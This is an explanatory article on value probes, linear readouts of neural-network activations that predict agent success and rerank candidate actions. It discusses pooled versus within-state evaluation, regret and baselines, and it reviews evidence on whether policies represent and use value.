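# Baselines and controls for value probes used to choose actions

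## What a value probe is and how it chooses actions

A value probe is a small statistical model that uses the activity inside an agent's neural network to predict how well the agent will do. The agent might be a robot arm's controller, or a language model clicking through a shopping site or working on a mathematics problem. To build a probe, researchers freeze the network, record its internal activity in many situations, note how each one turned out, and fit a simple formula that links the activity to the outcomes. They can then use the probe to choose actions. The network proposes several, the probe scores them, and the agent takes the one with the highest score. In several experiments, agents succeeded more often when they chose this way, but the reason is harder to establish because different facts about the network, the probe and the data could produce the same improvement.

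### Policy, value and critic

An agent's policy is the trained network that proposes actions. It takes in a state, which is the information the agent has at that moment (such as a camera image and an instruction, or all the text so far), and assigns probabilities to possible actions. An action can be as small as a token, the word fragment that language models output one at a time, or as large as a complete solution. The network's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes, layer by layer, between input and output.

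Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error, supplies the vocabulary for how good a situation is. In the standard notation, which OpenAI's *Part 1* sets out for beginners, the state value $V(s)$ is the total reward to expect if the agent starts in state $s$ and follows its policy from there. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect if the agent first takes action $a$, whether or not the policy favours it, and follows the policy afterwards. The gap between the two is the advantage:

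$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

Many tasks give a reward of 1 for success at the end and nothing otherwise. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that $V(s)$ is then the probability that the policy succeeds from $s$. Suppose a policy succeeds from some state 50% of the time, but 60% of the time if it goes left and 30% if it goes right. Then going left has an advantage of +0.10 and going right an advantage of −0.20. Value depends on the policy as well as the state, so the same chess position has a higher value for a stronger player.

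The usual way to estimate value is to train a critic, a separate model that takes the state as input and does not use the policy's activations. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for language models this roughly doubles the compute needed for training, because the critic is itself a large language model. A probe adds almost no compute by comparison, since the policy computes its activations anyway.

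### Where the labels come from

Researchers can't observe $V$ or $Q$ directly, so they have to construct the numbers that the probe learns to predict. The easy method uses finished episodes. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, which studies robot policies that map images and instructions to movements. They labelled every frame of 1,400 simulated attempts. A frame from a failed attempt got 0. A frame from a successful one got 0.99 raised to the number of steps left, so a frame 100 steps before the end got about 0.37. One attempt yields hundreds of labels this way, but they are crude. A promising state gets 0 if the attempt later fails, and among successful attempts the label depends only on the number of steps left.

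The more compute-intensive method is to return to the same state, let the policy continue from it many times (each continuation is a rollout), and average the results. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran 40 rollouts for each product an agent could click on in WebShop, a simulated shopping site. In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 128 for each plausible next token at a chosen point in a mathematical argument. They then subtracted the average over the candidates at that point to estimate how much better or worse each token is than the others.

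Even with 128 continuations per candidate, the estimated success rates are quite noisy. When the rates are near one half, the standard error is about 4.4 percentage points for a single candidate and about 6.3 for the difference between two. In Yang and colleagues' main dataset, the average gap between the best and worst candidates was only 7.3 points, so many of the orderings in the labels must be due to chance. To account for this, they excluded pairs less than 8 points apart when they scored the probe's ordering.

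Some labels are called values but don't measure the policy's expected outcome. In a second environment, a five-by-five grid with hidden obstacles, Luo and colleagues scored each move by the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, given what the agent had uncovered of the map so far. This is a sensible measure of a good move, but it doesn't account for what the agent will do next. The smallest model they tested went back and forth between the same moves in 81% of its attempts and reached the goal in 13%. For a policy like that, the expected outcome from a position near the goal is much worse than the distance suggests.

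### Fitting the probe

With labels in hand, the fitting is ordinary statistics. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on a network's intermediate layers while leaving the network itself alone. If $h$ is the list of activations at some layer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum:

$$\hat v = w \cdot h + b$$

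For labels on a continuous scale the common choice is ridge regression, which picks the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

$$\sum_i (v_i - w\cdot h_i - b)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises large weights, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly. For yes-or-no labels, logistic regression passes the same weighted sum through a curve that keeps the answer between 0 and 1:

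$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, fitted a probe of this kind to activations of 2,048 numbers, which gives it 2,049 adjustable parameters. Yang and colleagues got their best ordering of tokens from a probe that used just four numbers from one layer. Small as they are, such probes can still fit accidents of the training data, so careful studies test them on tasks that played no part in the fitting. (Control tasks, with deliberately meaningless labels, give a stricter check.)

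### Two ways to score a candidate

To choose an action, the researcher samples K candidate actions from the policy at one state, scores each one with the probe and keeps the highest-scoring one. This is called reranking, or best-of-K selection. The probe's input must differ between candidates, and it can come from two sources.

A value probe can read the policy's activations after a candidate action is added to the input. Yang and colleagues append a candidate token to the text, run the network one position further, and apply the probe there, before generating any of the continuation. Luo and colleagues use a variant in WebShop, where the products already appear in the prompt. They average the activations over each product's mention and train the probe on the differences.

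A probe can also be applied to the state that an action leads to. When rewards come only at the end, the value of an action is the expected value of the next state, $Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[V(s') \mid s,a]$, so a probe for state value can rank actions if the next states are available or can be predicted. Zhang and colleagues sample 16 movement sequences, play the first five actions of each in a simulator, and apply the probe to the resulting camera views (their selector also uses the simulator's own success signal and reward). Gao and colleagues did the equivalent with a critic in ALFWorld, a set of household tasks played through text. With four candidates at each step, a majority vote solved 56.9% of games. Choosing the candidate whose real next state the critic rated highest solved 70.4%, and using a trained model's predictions of the next states instead solved 66.4%. Much of the method's benefit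 therefore comes from knowing, or predicting well, what each action does.

### Only differences at the same state matter

Suppose a probe gives three candidates scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. Add 0.3 to all of them, or subtract 10, and the second candidate still wins. In general, if $c(s)$ is any quantity that depends on the state alone, then

$$\arg\max_a\,[\,g(s,a) + c(s)\,] = \arg\max_a\, g(s,a)$$

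*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) describes a game-playing network with one stream for state value and another for advantage. The paper relies on an old observation in reinforcement learning, that the agent needs only the advantage stream to choose an action.

A probe could predict $V(s)$ perfectly and still be useless for choosing actions, because it would give every candidate at $s$ the same score. Scoring the next states instead doesn't help if the probe detects only the task and the time elapsed, because those are the same for every next state. A probe can also be very wrong about the absolute chance of success and still always score the best action highest.

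Whether a probe's reported accuracy is evidence that it can choose well between actions depends on what the researchers compared. The most common measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn success gets a higher score than a randomly drawn failure, with ties counted as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. An across-state comparison draws the success and the failure from a pool of many tasks. A within-state comparison draws both from the same state or, when the candidates are whole solutions, from the same question.

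A probe can have a high AUROC when tasks are pooled and still be at chance within each task. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time on half the tasks and 10% of the time on the other half, and a probe gives the same high score to everything in the easy tasks and the same low score to everything in the hard ones. If we draw a random success and a random failure from the pool, the success comes from an easy task with probability 0.9 and the failure comes from a hard task with probability 0.9, so the probe orders them correctly with probability 0.81. With probability 0.18, both come from the same kind of task and their scores tie. Ties count half, which adds 0.09 and brings the pooled AUROC to 0.90. Within any one task, every score is the same, so the AUROC is 0.50 and the probe can't help choose between actions.

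Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found this example in the wild: two software-repair tasks, one of which an agent solved nine times in ten and the other once. They also showed why the problem gets worse with scale. Pooled AUROC is a weighted average,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = w\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{across}}$$

where $w$ is the share of success–failure pairs that come from the same task and the same model. With two tasks and ten attempts at each, $w$ is 0.18. In the benchmarks they studied it was below 0.0007, so the pooled figure contained practically no information about the comparisons that matter for choice. On one of those benchmarks, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate scored 0.945 pooled and exactly 0.500 within tasks.

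The same thing happens with real probes. Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, rebuilt a published type of probe that predicts from the first four tokens of a model's reasoning whether the answer will be right. Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, but among attempts at the same problem it was 0.496, no better than guessing. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a smaller drop for one measure of a model's token-by-token certainty, from 0.799 pooled to 0.583 on pairs of attempts at the same question, which is weak but better than guessing.

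Across-state prediction is still useful. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found it valuable for deciding which tasks should get more computing time. Choi and colleagues train their probe to predict the average reward for a prompt so they can subtract it as a reference level during training. The probe works well for that purpose, but it doesn't show which answer to a prompt is better.

### Pairwise accuracy and regret

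The natural measure for selection is pairwise accuracy, which is how often the probe scores the better of two candidates higher when both are at the same state and their values differ (again with half credit for ties). Studies differ in how strictly they hold the state fixed. Zhang and colleagues report about 92% for pairs of frames from the same task and timestep. This matching rules out task and timestep as explanations, but the two frames still come from different attempts, in which the robot may already have done quite different things. Telling a botched attempt from a smooth one is easier than telling apart two movements the robot could make next. Yang and colleagues compared tokens at exactly the same point and got 58.7% on a closely related measure, where guessing gives 50%.

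Pairwise accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, while regret is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the one the selector picked. Suppose three candidates have success rates of 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20, and a probe swaps the top two. It orders two of the three pairs correctly and has a regret of 0.02. If the second rate were 0.22 instead, the same swap would give the same pairwise accuracy but a regret of 0.38. In Yang and colleagues' data, a random pick had an average regret of 0.0355 and the best probe 0.0323, so the probe achieved about 9% of a perfect selector's improvement over random.

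A critic with modest pairwise accuracy can still raise success substantially. Gao and colleagues' critic raised success from 56.9% to 70.4%, although it ordered only 57% of 195 same-state action pairs correctly. It was right on 11 of the 12 pairs in which one action succeeded in all three test continuations and the other in none. Most of its errors were on pairs where the choice made little difference to success, or where three continuations were too few to tell which action was better.

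### Useful, represented, used

Suppose a probe orders candidate actions correctly at the same state, and the agent that follows it succeeds more often. People may take that result to support any of three claims, each of which needs different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the probe is useful, and a fair comparison of success rates is enough to settle it. Someone who only wants a better agent doesn't need to test the stronger claims. When Yang and colleagues used their probe to pick tokens at up to 64 uncertain points in a solution, the share of continuations that reached the right answer rose from 50.2% to 54.5%. The 95% interval for the gain was 0.6 to 8.3 points.

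A stronger claim is that the policy represents value, meaning that its activations already contain a quantity that tracks the expected outcome, not just information from which a probe can compute one. For example, a robot policy's activations may well encode the positions of the gripper and the plate. A probe trained on outcomes can learn that a small distance between them goes with success, and it may then select good movements even if nothing in the policy represents success.

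The strongest claim is that the policy uses its representation of value when it acts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) recommend testing for use directly by removing or changing the information and checking whether behaviour changes as expected. Some philosophers make use part of the definition of representation. Under Harding's criteria, summarised in *Representation in large language models* (2025), a system represents a property only if its activations carry information about the property and the system uses that information for the task.

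Luo and colleagues give a reason to treat the claims separately. In the grid, their probe identified the best move while the policy chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, and the reverse happened in under 2%. In WebShop, only the probe was right in about 40% to 44% of states, and only the policy was right in 8% to 13%. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction by the amount the readout implied barely changed the policy's preferences. If the policy does represent value in these cases, it often fails to act on it. Alternatively, the probe may have learned from its thousands of labelled examples to compute something that the policy never computed.

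There are three views of what a successful value probe shows. The first is that the policy already represents value and the probe reads it out. The second is that the probe learned value from its own training labels, using the activations as good general-purpose features. The third is that an easier-to-obtain signal, such as the probability the policy gives to each action or its answer when asked, would have chosen actions just as well.

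## The case that policies already represent value

An agent that acts well has to favour actions that lead to good outcomes. According to the first view, predicting outcomes helps a network choose such actions, so training should produce networks that make these predictions and represent them in their activations. If a probe that only takes a weighted sum of the activations can recover value, the policy probably did most of the computation.

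Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect this. It comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. The best policy under that rule satisfies

$$\log \pi^*(a \mid s) = \frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\tau}$$

where $\pi^*(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, $Q^*$ and $V^*$ are values that include the bonus, and $\tau$ sets how strongly the policy prefers better actions. The log-probabilities of this ideal policy are simply its advantages, divided by a constant. Xu and colleagues offer this as motivation and not as proof, since real language models are not optimal in this sense. It also supports only part of the claim. A network could compute advantages directly and never compute $V(s)$. And if the ideal case held,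 anyone could read the advantages from the output probabilities without a probe.

The other half of the argument is that value is often easy to extract. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and it reached an AUROC of 0.956 with 20 training problems. A probe can't learn an elaborate calculation from 20 examples, so it must have relied on a pattern that was already prominent in the activations. But they trained on one solution per problem, so the pattern could be the problem's difficulty rather than the solution's quality.

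### Game-playing agents

In *Finding the estimate of the value of a state in RL agents*, Dumas, Laurito and colleagues looked for value estimates inside agents that play Pong. They mostly studied an agent with two separate networks, a value network that learned to predict reward and a policy network that chose the moves. If the policy network also represents value, that would be good evidence for the first view, because nobody trained it to.

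They first tried to find value without labels. Pong is a zero-sum game, so a position worth $v$ to one player is worth $-v$ to the other. They trained a probe on the same moments from both players' perspectives so that the two scores cancelled out, with an extra term to stop it from scoring everything as zero. In the late layers of the value network, this probe found value. In the policy network, it found which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching. Scores based on those features also cancel out, because a ball on one player's side is on the far side for the opponent.

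A second probe, trained on the value network's outputs, did find value in the policy network. But the ball's position and direction largely determine who is about to win the point, so a probe trained with labels could have computed value from those features. The experiment was exploratory and produced no numerical scores. The value network was also inaccurate, mostly rating positions as even until the ball had passed the paddle. The result suggests value was less prominent in the policy network than the features it depends on.

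Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) got much higher numbers in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. In Sokoban the player pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Their network has a shared body with two outputs, an actor head that chooses moves and a critic head that predicts future reward. They trained a probe on the body's activations to predict the critic head's output. The probe explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variation in that output, depending on the layer, when it read the whole board, and between 41.0% and 79.2% when it read one square at a time.

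Taufeeque and colleagues suspect that the whole-board probe was counting the squares the agent had yet to walk across. That number almost fully determines the value, because the agent loses 0.1 points with every step, and their other probes show that the network represents the agent's future path. A probe given only the average of the activations over the board did nearly as well, explaining 95.2% to 99.5%. They also looked for signs that the network assigned values to competing plans and picked the best one. They found none, though they have low confidence in that conclusion. So they could read the value of the agent's situation from the network, but not the values of its options, which a selector needs.

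### When the network has a critic head

We should expect value to be readable in the Sokoban network, because the network was trained to predict it. The critic head computes a weighted sum of the last shared layer's 256 units, plus a constant, so it is already a linear probe on that layer, fitted over two billion steps of play. A second probe trained to imitate the critic head can show where in the network value becomes readable, but not that a policy would learn to represent value without being trained to predict it.

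The critic head is also the baseline for any new probe, which is worth having only if it picks better actions than the head does. The head needs no new labels, and researchers can use it to rank actions by applying it to the states those actions lead to. A new probe might do better if researchers train it on real outcomes and the head's estimates are poor, as they were in Pong. A probe trained on the head's own outputs is unlikely to do better, because it learns the head's mistakes too.

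### POISE and the value of a prompt

Policies that were never trained to predict value, such as most language models, provide a better test. These models learn to predict text, and many then go through reinforcement learning that makes rewarded answers more likely, often without a critic.

Choi and colleagues designed a training method, POISE, around a value probe for such models. During reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt and a checker gives the answer a reward of 1 or 0. Training then makes the answer more likely if the reward exceeds a baseline, and less likely if it falls short. The ideal baseline is close to the policy's average reward on that prompt, and POISE uses a linear probe to predict it. The probe reads activations from the end of the prompt and the end of the model's reasoning, along with the average entropy of the model's token predictions (a measure of how uncertain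 they were). Its label for attempt $i$ is the average reward of the other attempts at the same prompt:

$$\hat V_{-i}(x) = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $K$ is the number of attempts and $r_j$ is the reward for attempt $j$. Leaving out the attempt's own reward stops the probe from learning to check that particular answer. POISE also samples two answers to each prompt and uses the activations from one to set the baseline for the other, because a baseline that depended on the answer being judged would bias the training. When Choi and colleagues used each answer's own activations to set its baseline, the trained model averaged 40.7% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.1% for the full method.

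POISE can't rank actions by itself because its target is a property of the prompt. At best, its success is evidence that the policy represents $V(s)$.

To see how much the activations contribute, Choi and colleagues compared the probe with a separate critic, a copy of the policy retrained to predict success from the prompt. They trained both on 4,096 examples. The probe's predictions correlated better with actual success rates than the critic's did in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. For the language model Qwen3-4B on a set of competition mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.870 for the probe and 0.676 for the critic. On a coding dataset, the critic's correlation was only 0.056, so it had learned almost nothing there and was an easy baseline to beat.

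The comparison also gave the probe more information, because the probe was given a complete attempt and the critic was given only the prompt. In an ablation on the same model and the same kind of problems, a probe that used only the prompt's activations had a correlation of 0.569, lower than the critic's 0.676, though the two experiments weren't identical. The full probe scored 0.834 in the ablation. Entropy alone reached 0.780, so most of the probe's accuracy was available from the output probabilities. The choice of layer made little difference. With the entropy figures included, activations from layer 1 gave 0.807 and those from layer 19 gave 0.834. If the policy computed its chances of success over many layers, the gap would probably be larger.

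POISE is weaker evidence for an internal estimate of value than the comparison with the critic suggests, but that doesn't make it less useful. Its average score across 17 benchmarks was slightly higher than that of training with a conventional critic (58.1% vs. 57.2% on one model and 49.9% vs. 49.3% on another), and it didn't require training a second large model.

### CLUE and the distance to past successes

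*CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) is more relevant to choosing actions because it compares solutions to the same question. Its readout is meant to be as simple as possible, on the grounds that if a crude rule works, the structure must already be in the activations.

They record the activations at every layer when the model starts its reasoning and again when it finishes, and subtract the first from the second. They do this for 10,000 correct and 10,000 incorrect solutions to past problems, and average each group to get a "success" centroid and a "failure" centroid. To rank new solutions, they measure how far each one's change in activations, $\Delta h$, lies from the success centroid $C$, averaging over the $L$ layers:

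$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \lVert \Delta h_l - C_l \rVert$$

The solution with the smallest distance is ranked first. Liang and colleagues also tried a vote among the 16 best-ranked solutions. They compared both methods with majority voting, which takes the most common answer among all 64 solutions. They tested three models on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The figures below are percentages of questions answered correctly.

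| Model and test | Average solution | Majority of 64 | CLUE's top pick | Vote among CLUE's top 16 | At least one of 64 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 24 | 45.0 | 56.7 | 66.7 | 70.0 | 76.7 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, AIME 25 | 35.0 | 36.7 | 40.0 | 43.3 | 63.3 |
| Nemotron-1.5B, GPQA | 41.9 | 44.4 | 46.5 | 44.4 | 83.8 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 24 | 79.2 | 80.0 | 83.3 | 80.0 | 86.7 |
| Polaris-4B, AIME 25 | 75.4 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 | 90.0 |
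| Polaris-4B, GPQA | 55.2 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 59.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 24 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 90.0 | 93.3 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 25 | 75.8 | 83.3 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 93.3 |
| DeepSeek-8B, GPQA | 54.9 | 61.1 | 56.6 | 62.6 | 94.9 |

The best result is in the first row, where CLUE raised accuracy from 56.7% to 70.0%. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so that is a gain of four questions. The vote among CLUE's top 16 beat majority voting in seven of the nine cases and tied in the other two. CLUE's top pick was less reliable, beating majority voting in four cases, tying in two and losing in three. For Polaris-4B on GPQA, it did worse than a solution chosen at random.

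CLUE has no trained parameters in the sense that no optimiser adjusts any weights. It still learns from 20,000 labels, because the centroids are averages of labelled examples. With ordinary squared distances, asking which of two centroids is nearer would be exactly the same as applying a linear probe:

$$\lVert x - f\rVert^2 - \lVert x - c\rVert^2 = 2(c-f)\cdot x + \text{constant}$$

where $x$ is the new solution's change in activations, $c$ is the success centroid and $f$ is the failure centroid. The weights are just the difference between the two centroids. CLUE's own distance is a little different, but it belongs to the same family. It has less freedom than an ordinary probe to fit accidents of the data, which does help the first view.

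Liang and colleagues also found that the method worked better on models trained by reinforcement learning than on models trained to imitate good solutions. They suggest that imitation gives a model no examples of failure, so training doesn't push it to represent how failure differs from success. If they're right, the finding fits the first view, because a policy would represent value when its training rewarded it for success. The evidence is thin, though, because they compared only two models of each kind, and the models differed in other ways as well. They also had Nemotron-1.5B read and rank another model's solutions, which raised accuracy on AIME 24 from 76.7% to 80.0%, a gain of one question. Because Nemotron-1.5B was acting as a critic there, the result is little evidence about whether the policy that wrote the solutions represents value.

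### Removing the neurons that predict value

Xu and colleagues tested whether a policy needs the information that a value probe can read from it. They located the activations that their probe relied on and switched them off.

They trained a probe, a small two-layer network, to predict at each token whether the model would eventually give the right answer. They then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the least important, and found that it predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of them. They call the remaining inputs value neurons, where a neuron is one number in a layer's activations. When the probe read the activations from before the model began its answer, its average AUROC over four models and two benchmarks was only 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the length of the question.

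The ablation had a much larger effect. They took a 7-billion-parameter model that solved 75.2% of the problems in MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, and set the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer to zero. Accuracy fell to 20.3% on average across four choices of layer, and to 1.2% in the worst case, layer 5. Zeroing the same number of random neurons left average accuracy at 74.6%. Zeroing the neurons most useful for predicting the next token, found in the same way, left it at 76.4%.

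Damage of this size shows that the model needs these neurons, but they may do something other than represent value. Some might track the quantities in a problem, for example. A model that tracks quantities well tends to succeed, so a value probe would rely on those neurons, and removing them would make the model much worse at mathematics. Xu and colleagues tried to rule out general damage by testing recall of facts. Removing value neurons in layer 2 lowered accuracy on MATH500 by 38.2 percentage points, while accuracy on two sets of factual questions rose by 3.6 points on one and fell by 3.0 on the other. This makes general damage less likely, but a factual answer takes a few words and a mathematical solution takes hundreds, so a small disturbance at each step has far more chances to make the solution fail.

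The probe may instead have picked neurons with unusually large activations, which can matter to a network for reasons unrelated to value. When Xu and colleagues zeroed four other groups of unusually large or influential components in layer 2, the MATH500 score fell by at most 9.4 points. They still list large activations as a possible confound. They also don't know whether a probe trained on different attempts would select the same neurons, and they describe their causal evidence as preliminary. Nell Watson has carried out a preregistered independent replication, but the paper doesn't give its results.

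Two further findings favour the view that policies already represent value. The value neurons in the 7-billion-parameter model overlap with those in the base model from which it was trained. When the top 1% of neurons from each model are pooled, about 28% are in both sets, compared with 0.5% by chance. So whatever these neurons represent was partly in place before reinforcement learning began. Xu and colleagues also trained a probe to predict how much each paragraph of a solution changes the chance of success. When they used it to choose among four candidates for each next step, average accuracy on MATH500 across three models was 72.3%, against 66.1% for a random choice. This does test selection, because the candidates all continue from the same point. But the probe's training labels came from repeated rollouts, so it may have learned how much each paragraph helps from those labels rather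 than from a quantity the policy had already computed.

### Whether the policy uses what the probe reads

Yuan and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion from Xu and colleagues. They find that models carry a strong signal of their own errors, but that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their probe reads the activations at the last token of a finished solution and predicts whether the answer is wrong. Its AUROC was 0.953 on 200 new problems for a 3-billion-parameter model, and between 0.72 and 0.85 for four other models.

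To control for difficulty, they sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong solutions to the problems that had both. In the four models they tabulate, wrong solutions got higher error scores, by 0.13 to 0.69 standard deviations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.54 to 0.69 within a problem, so most of the 0.953 probably comes from telling hard problems from easy ones.

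They then tried to improve the models' answers in four ways:

- **Steering.** They shifted the activations away from the probe's error direction while the model wrote. At the best settings, accuracy rose from 53% to 56% in the 3-billion-parameter model and from 60% to 64% in a 7-billion-parameter one. The strongest shift reduced the smaller model to 47%.
- **Selection.** They sampled 12 solutions and kept the one with the lowest error score. The smaller model got 62%, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for majority voting. The larger got 70%, compared with 72% and 75%.
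- **Self-correction.** They asked the model to revise answers. Revising everything cost 3 points. Revising only the answers that were actually wrong gained 1 point.
- **Patching.** They copied activations from a correct solution into a new attempt. An equal blend of the two reduced the smaller model's accuracy from 65% to zero and the larger model's from 33% to 7%.

These failures don't all bear on whether the policy uses the signal. Selection leaves the policy unchanged, so it tests only whether the probe can rank solutions. This probe was never trained on two solutions to the same problem, so its poor ranking isn't very surprising. Self-correction barely helped even with perfect knowledge of which answers were wrong, so the obstacle was the models' ability to revise. Patching replaced the entire activations, not just the part related to error, and would probably disrupt a model whether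 or not it used an error signal. When Yuan and colleagues instead subtracted only the error direction on the same problems, the larger model's accuracy rose from 33% to 47%. All of the larger model's accuracies in that experiment are multiples of one fifteenth, so the rise may be only two problems.

Steering is the most relevant of the four, but a policy could use the signal and still fail to improve under steering. If a model monitors its own errors and rechecks its work when the signal is high, turning the signal down would make it check less, and its accuracy might fall. A better test would raise the apparent value of one option and see whether the policy then prefers it. Luo and colleagues did something close to this when they shifted activations along their probe's direction, and the policy's preferences barely changed.

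The Sokoban network shows that such a test can succeed. Taufeeque and colleagues used a probe that predicted which way each box would move next. When they edited the activations to change its prediction, the agent's behaviour changed to match in 49.3% of cases. A similar probe for the agent's own movements was also fairly accurate, but editing the activations along its direction worked in only 7.1% of cases. So a quantity can be readable from a network's activations without having much effect on its behaviour. They report this test for four probes, but not for the value probe.

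## The case that the probe learns value from general features

A critic is usually a neural network whose earlier layers turn the state into a list of numbers, called features, and whose last layer combines them into a prediction with a weighted sum. A linear value probe does the same with the policy's activations. Training a critic adjusts both the features and the weights, while training a probe adjusts only the weights. A value probe is therefore a small critic that uses the policy's features and learns from its labels how those features relate to success. If it works, the policy's activations must describe the situation well, but the policy may never have estimated how the situation will end.

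A rough description of a question can be enough for a probe to predict whether a model will answer it correctly. Suppose a language model gets 80% of science questions right and 30% of history questions. It has to represent a question's topic to answer it, so a probe can read the topic from its activations. After training on a few hundred graded answers, the probe will give science questions high scores and history questions low ones. The model doesn't need to represent its own weakness in history, because the probe learned about that from the grades.

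### Changing the source of the features

If the probe only needs a good description of the situation, a description from another source should work about as well. Researchers can test this by changing only the source of the features and keeping the labels, the probe and the test examples the same.

| Source of the features | What a tie with the policy suggests | What a gap in the policy's favour suggests |
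|---|---|---|
| Random projection (random weighted sums of the raw input) | A weighted sum of the raw input predicts the outcome about as well | The network's processing makes the outcome easier to predict |
| Untrained copy of the policy's network | The architecture and the input format are enough | Training improved the features, though perhaps for some other purpose |
| Embedding model (a network that summarises text for uses such as search) | A general description of the text is enough | The policy describes the situation better, or has information about itself |
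| Another model of similar size | The probe needs nothing specific to this policy | The policy has information about itself, or is simply the better model |

The third comparison has an equivalent in robotics, where general-purpose image encoders nearly matched the policies that Zhang and colleagues probed.

A gap in the last row is ambiguous, but researchers can resolve it by having each model predict the other as well as itself. Let $u_{XY}$ be the AUROC when features from model $X$ predict the success of model $Y$. The average advantage of predicting oneself is then

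$$\frac{(u_{AA} + u_{BB}) - (u_{AB} + u_{BA})}{2}$$

If model $A$ just has better features, $u_{AA}$ and $u_{AB}$ both rise and the effect cancels out. The same happens if $A$'s successes are easier to predict, because that raises $u_{AA}$ and $u_{BA}$.

### A network with random weights

A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, compared a trained policy with an untrained copy that had random weights. The policy builds molecules step by step from purchasable ingredients and was trained with a reward for drug-likeness, a standard score that chemists compute from a molecule's structure. They collected 256 activations for each of 32,054 molecules and fitted a linear probe to predict drug-likeness. The probe explained 58.6% of the variance. The same kind of probe, fitted to the untrained copy's activations for the same molecules, explained 58.1%. Across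 the eleven chemical properties they tested, training raised the probe's score by at most 0.036.

Training changed the policy, since the trained network designs drug-like molecules and the untrained one can't. But the probe couldn't detect the change. The molecule's structure determines its drug-likeness, and the network receives that structure as input. Random layers mix the input into many combinations without destroying it, and the probe learns from its labels which combinations go with a high score. A linear model that used standard chemical descriptors and no network did slightly better, at 61.2%.

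The probe did about as well on a network with random weights, which has no estimate of reward, so its success on the trained network is poor evidence of an internal estimate there. A S and colleagues tried only one set of random weights, but the gap is so small that another set is unlikely to change the conclusion. A bigger limitation is that drug-likeness is a fixed formula applied to the current molecule. The value of a half-finished proof depends on what the policy writes next, so an untrained network may be much less useful for predicting it.

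### How much the question gives away

Most of the relevant experiments on language models involve predicting whether a model will answer a question correctly. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, tried to predict which questions LLaMA-3-8B would answer correctly without using its internals. They gave each question to a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters, far too small to store many of the answers, and trained a classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier's AUROC was 0.826 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions, and between 0.667 and 0.701 on five other datasets.

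Some of this came from flaws in the datasets. In ParaRel, the only accepted answer for Daniel Bernoulli's field of work is "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A classifier can learn that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong, which helps it predict the labels but is unrelated to the model's knowledge.

A small neural network trained as a probe on LLaMA's own activations scored 0.888 on ParaRel, 0.062 higher than the encoder. Seo and colleagues then tested both on subject areas that weren't in the training data. The encoder fell to 0.576 and the probe to 0.703, so both had relied heavily on subject area, but the probe's advantage doubled to 0.128.

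*FactCheckmate* (2024), by contrast, reports that classifiers using only the questions were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing, while classifiers using the activations were right more than 70% of the time. How much can be predicted from the question alone evidently depends on the dataset and the classifier, so a question-only baseline that does no better than guessing in one study doesn't rule out shortcuts in another.

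Seo and colleagues treat whatever a small encoder can't predict as information about LLaMA itself. Some of it may instead be information about the questions that the encoder misses, since LLaMA is about 350 times larger and probably represents the questions better. A fairer comparison would use another model of about LLaMA's size.

### Predicting another model's successes

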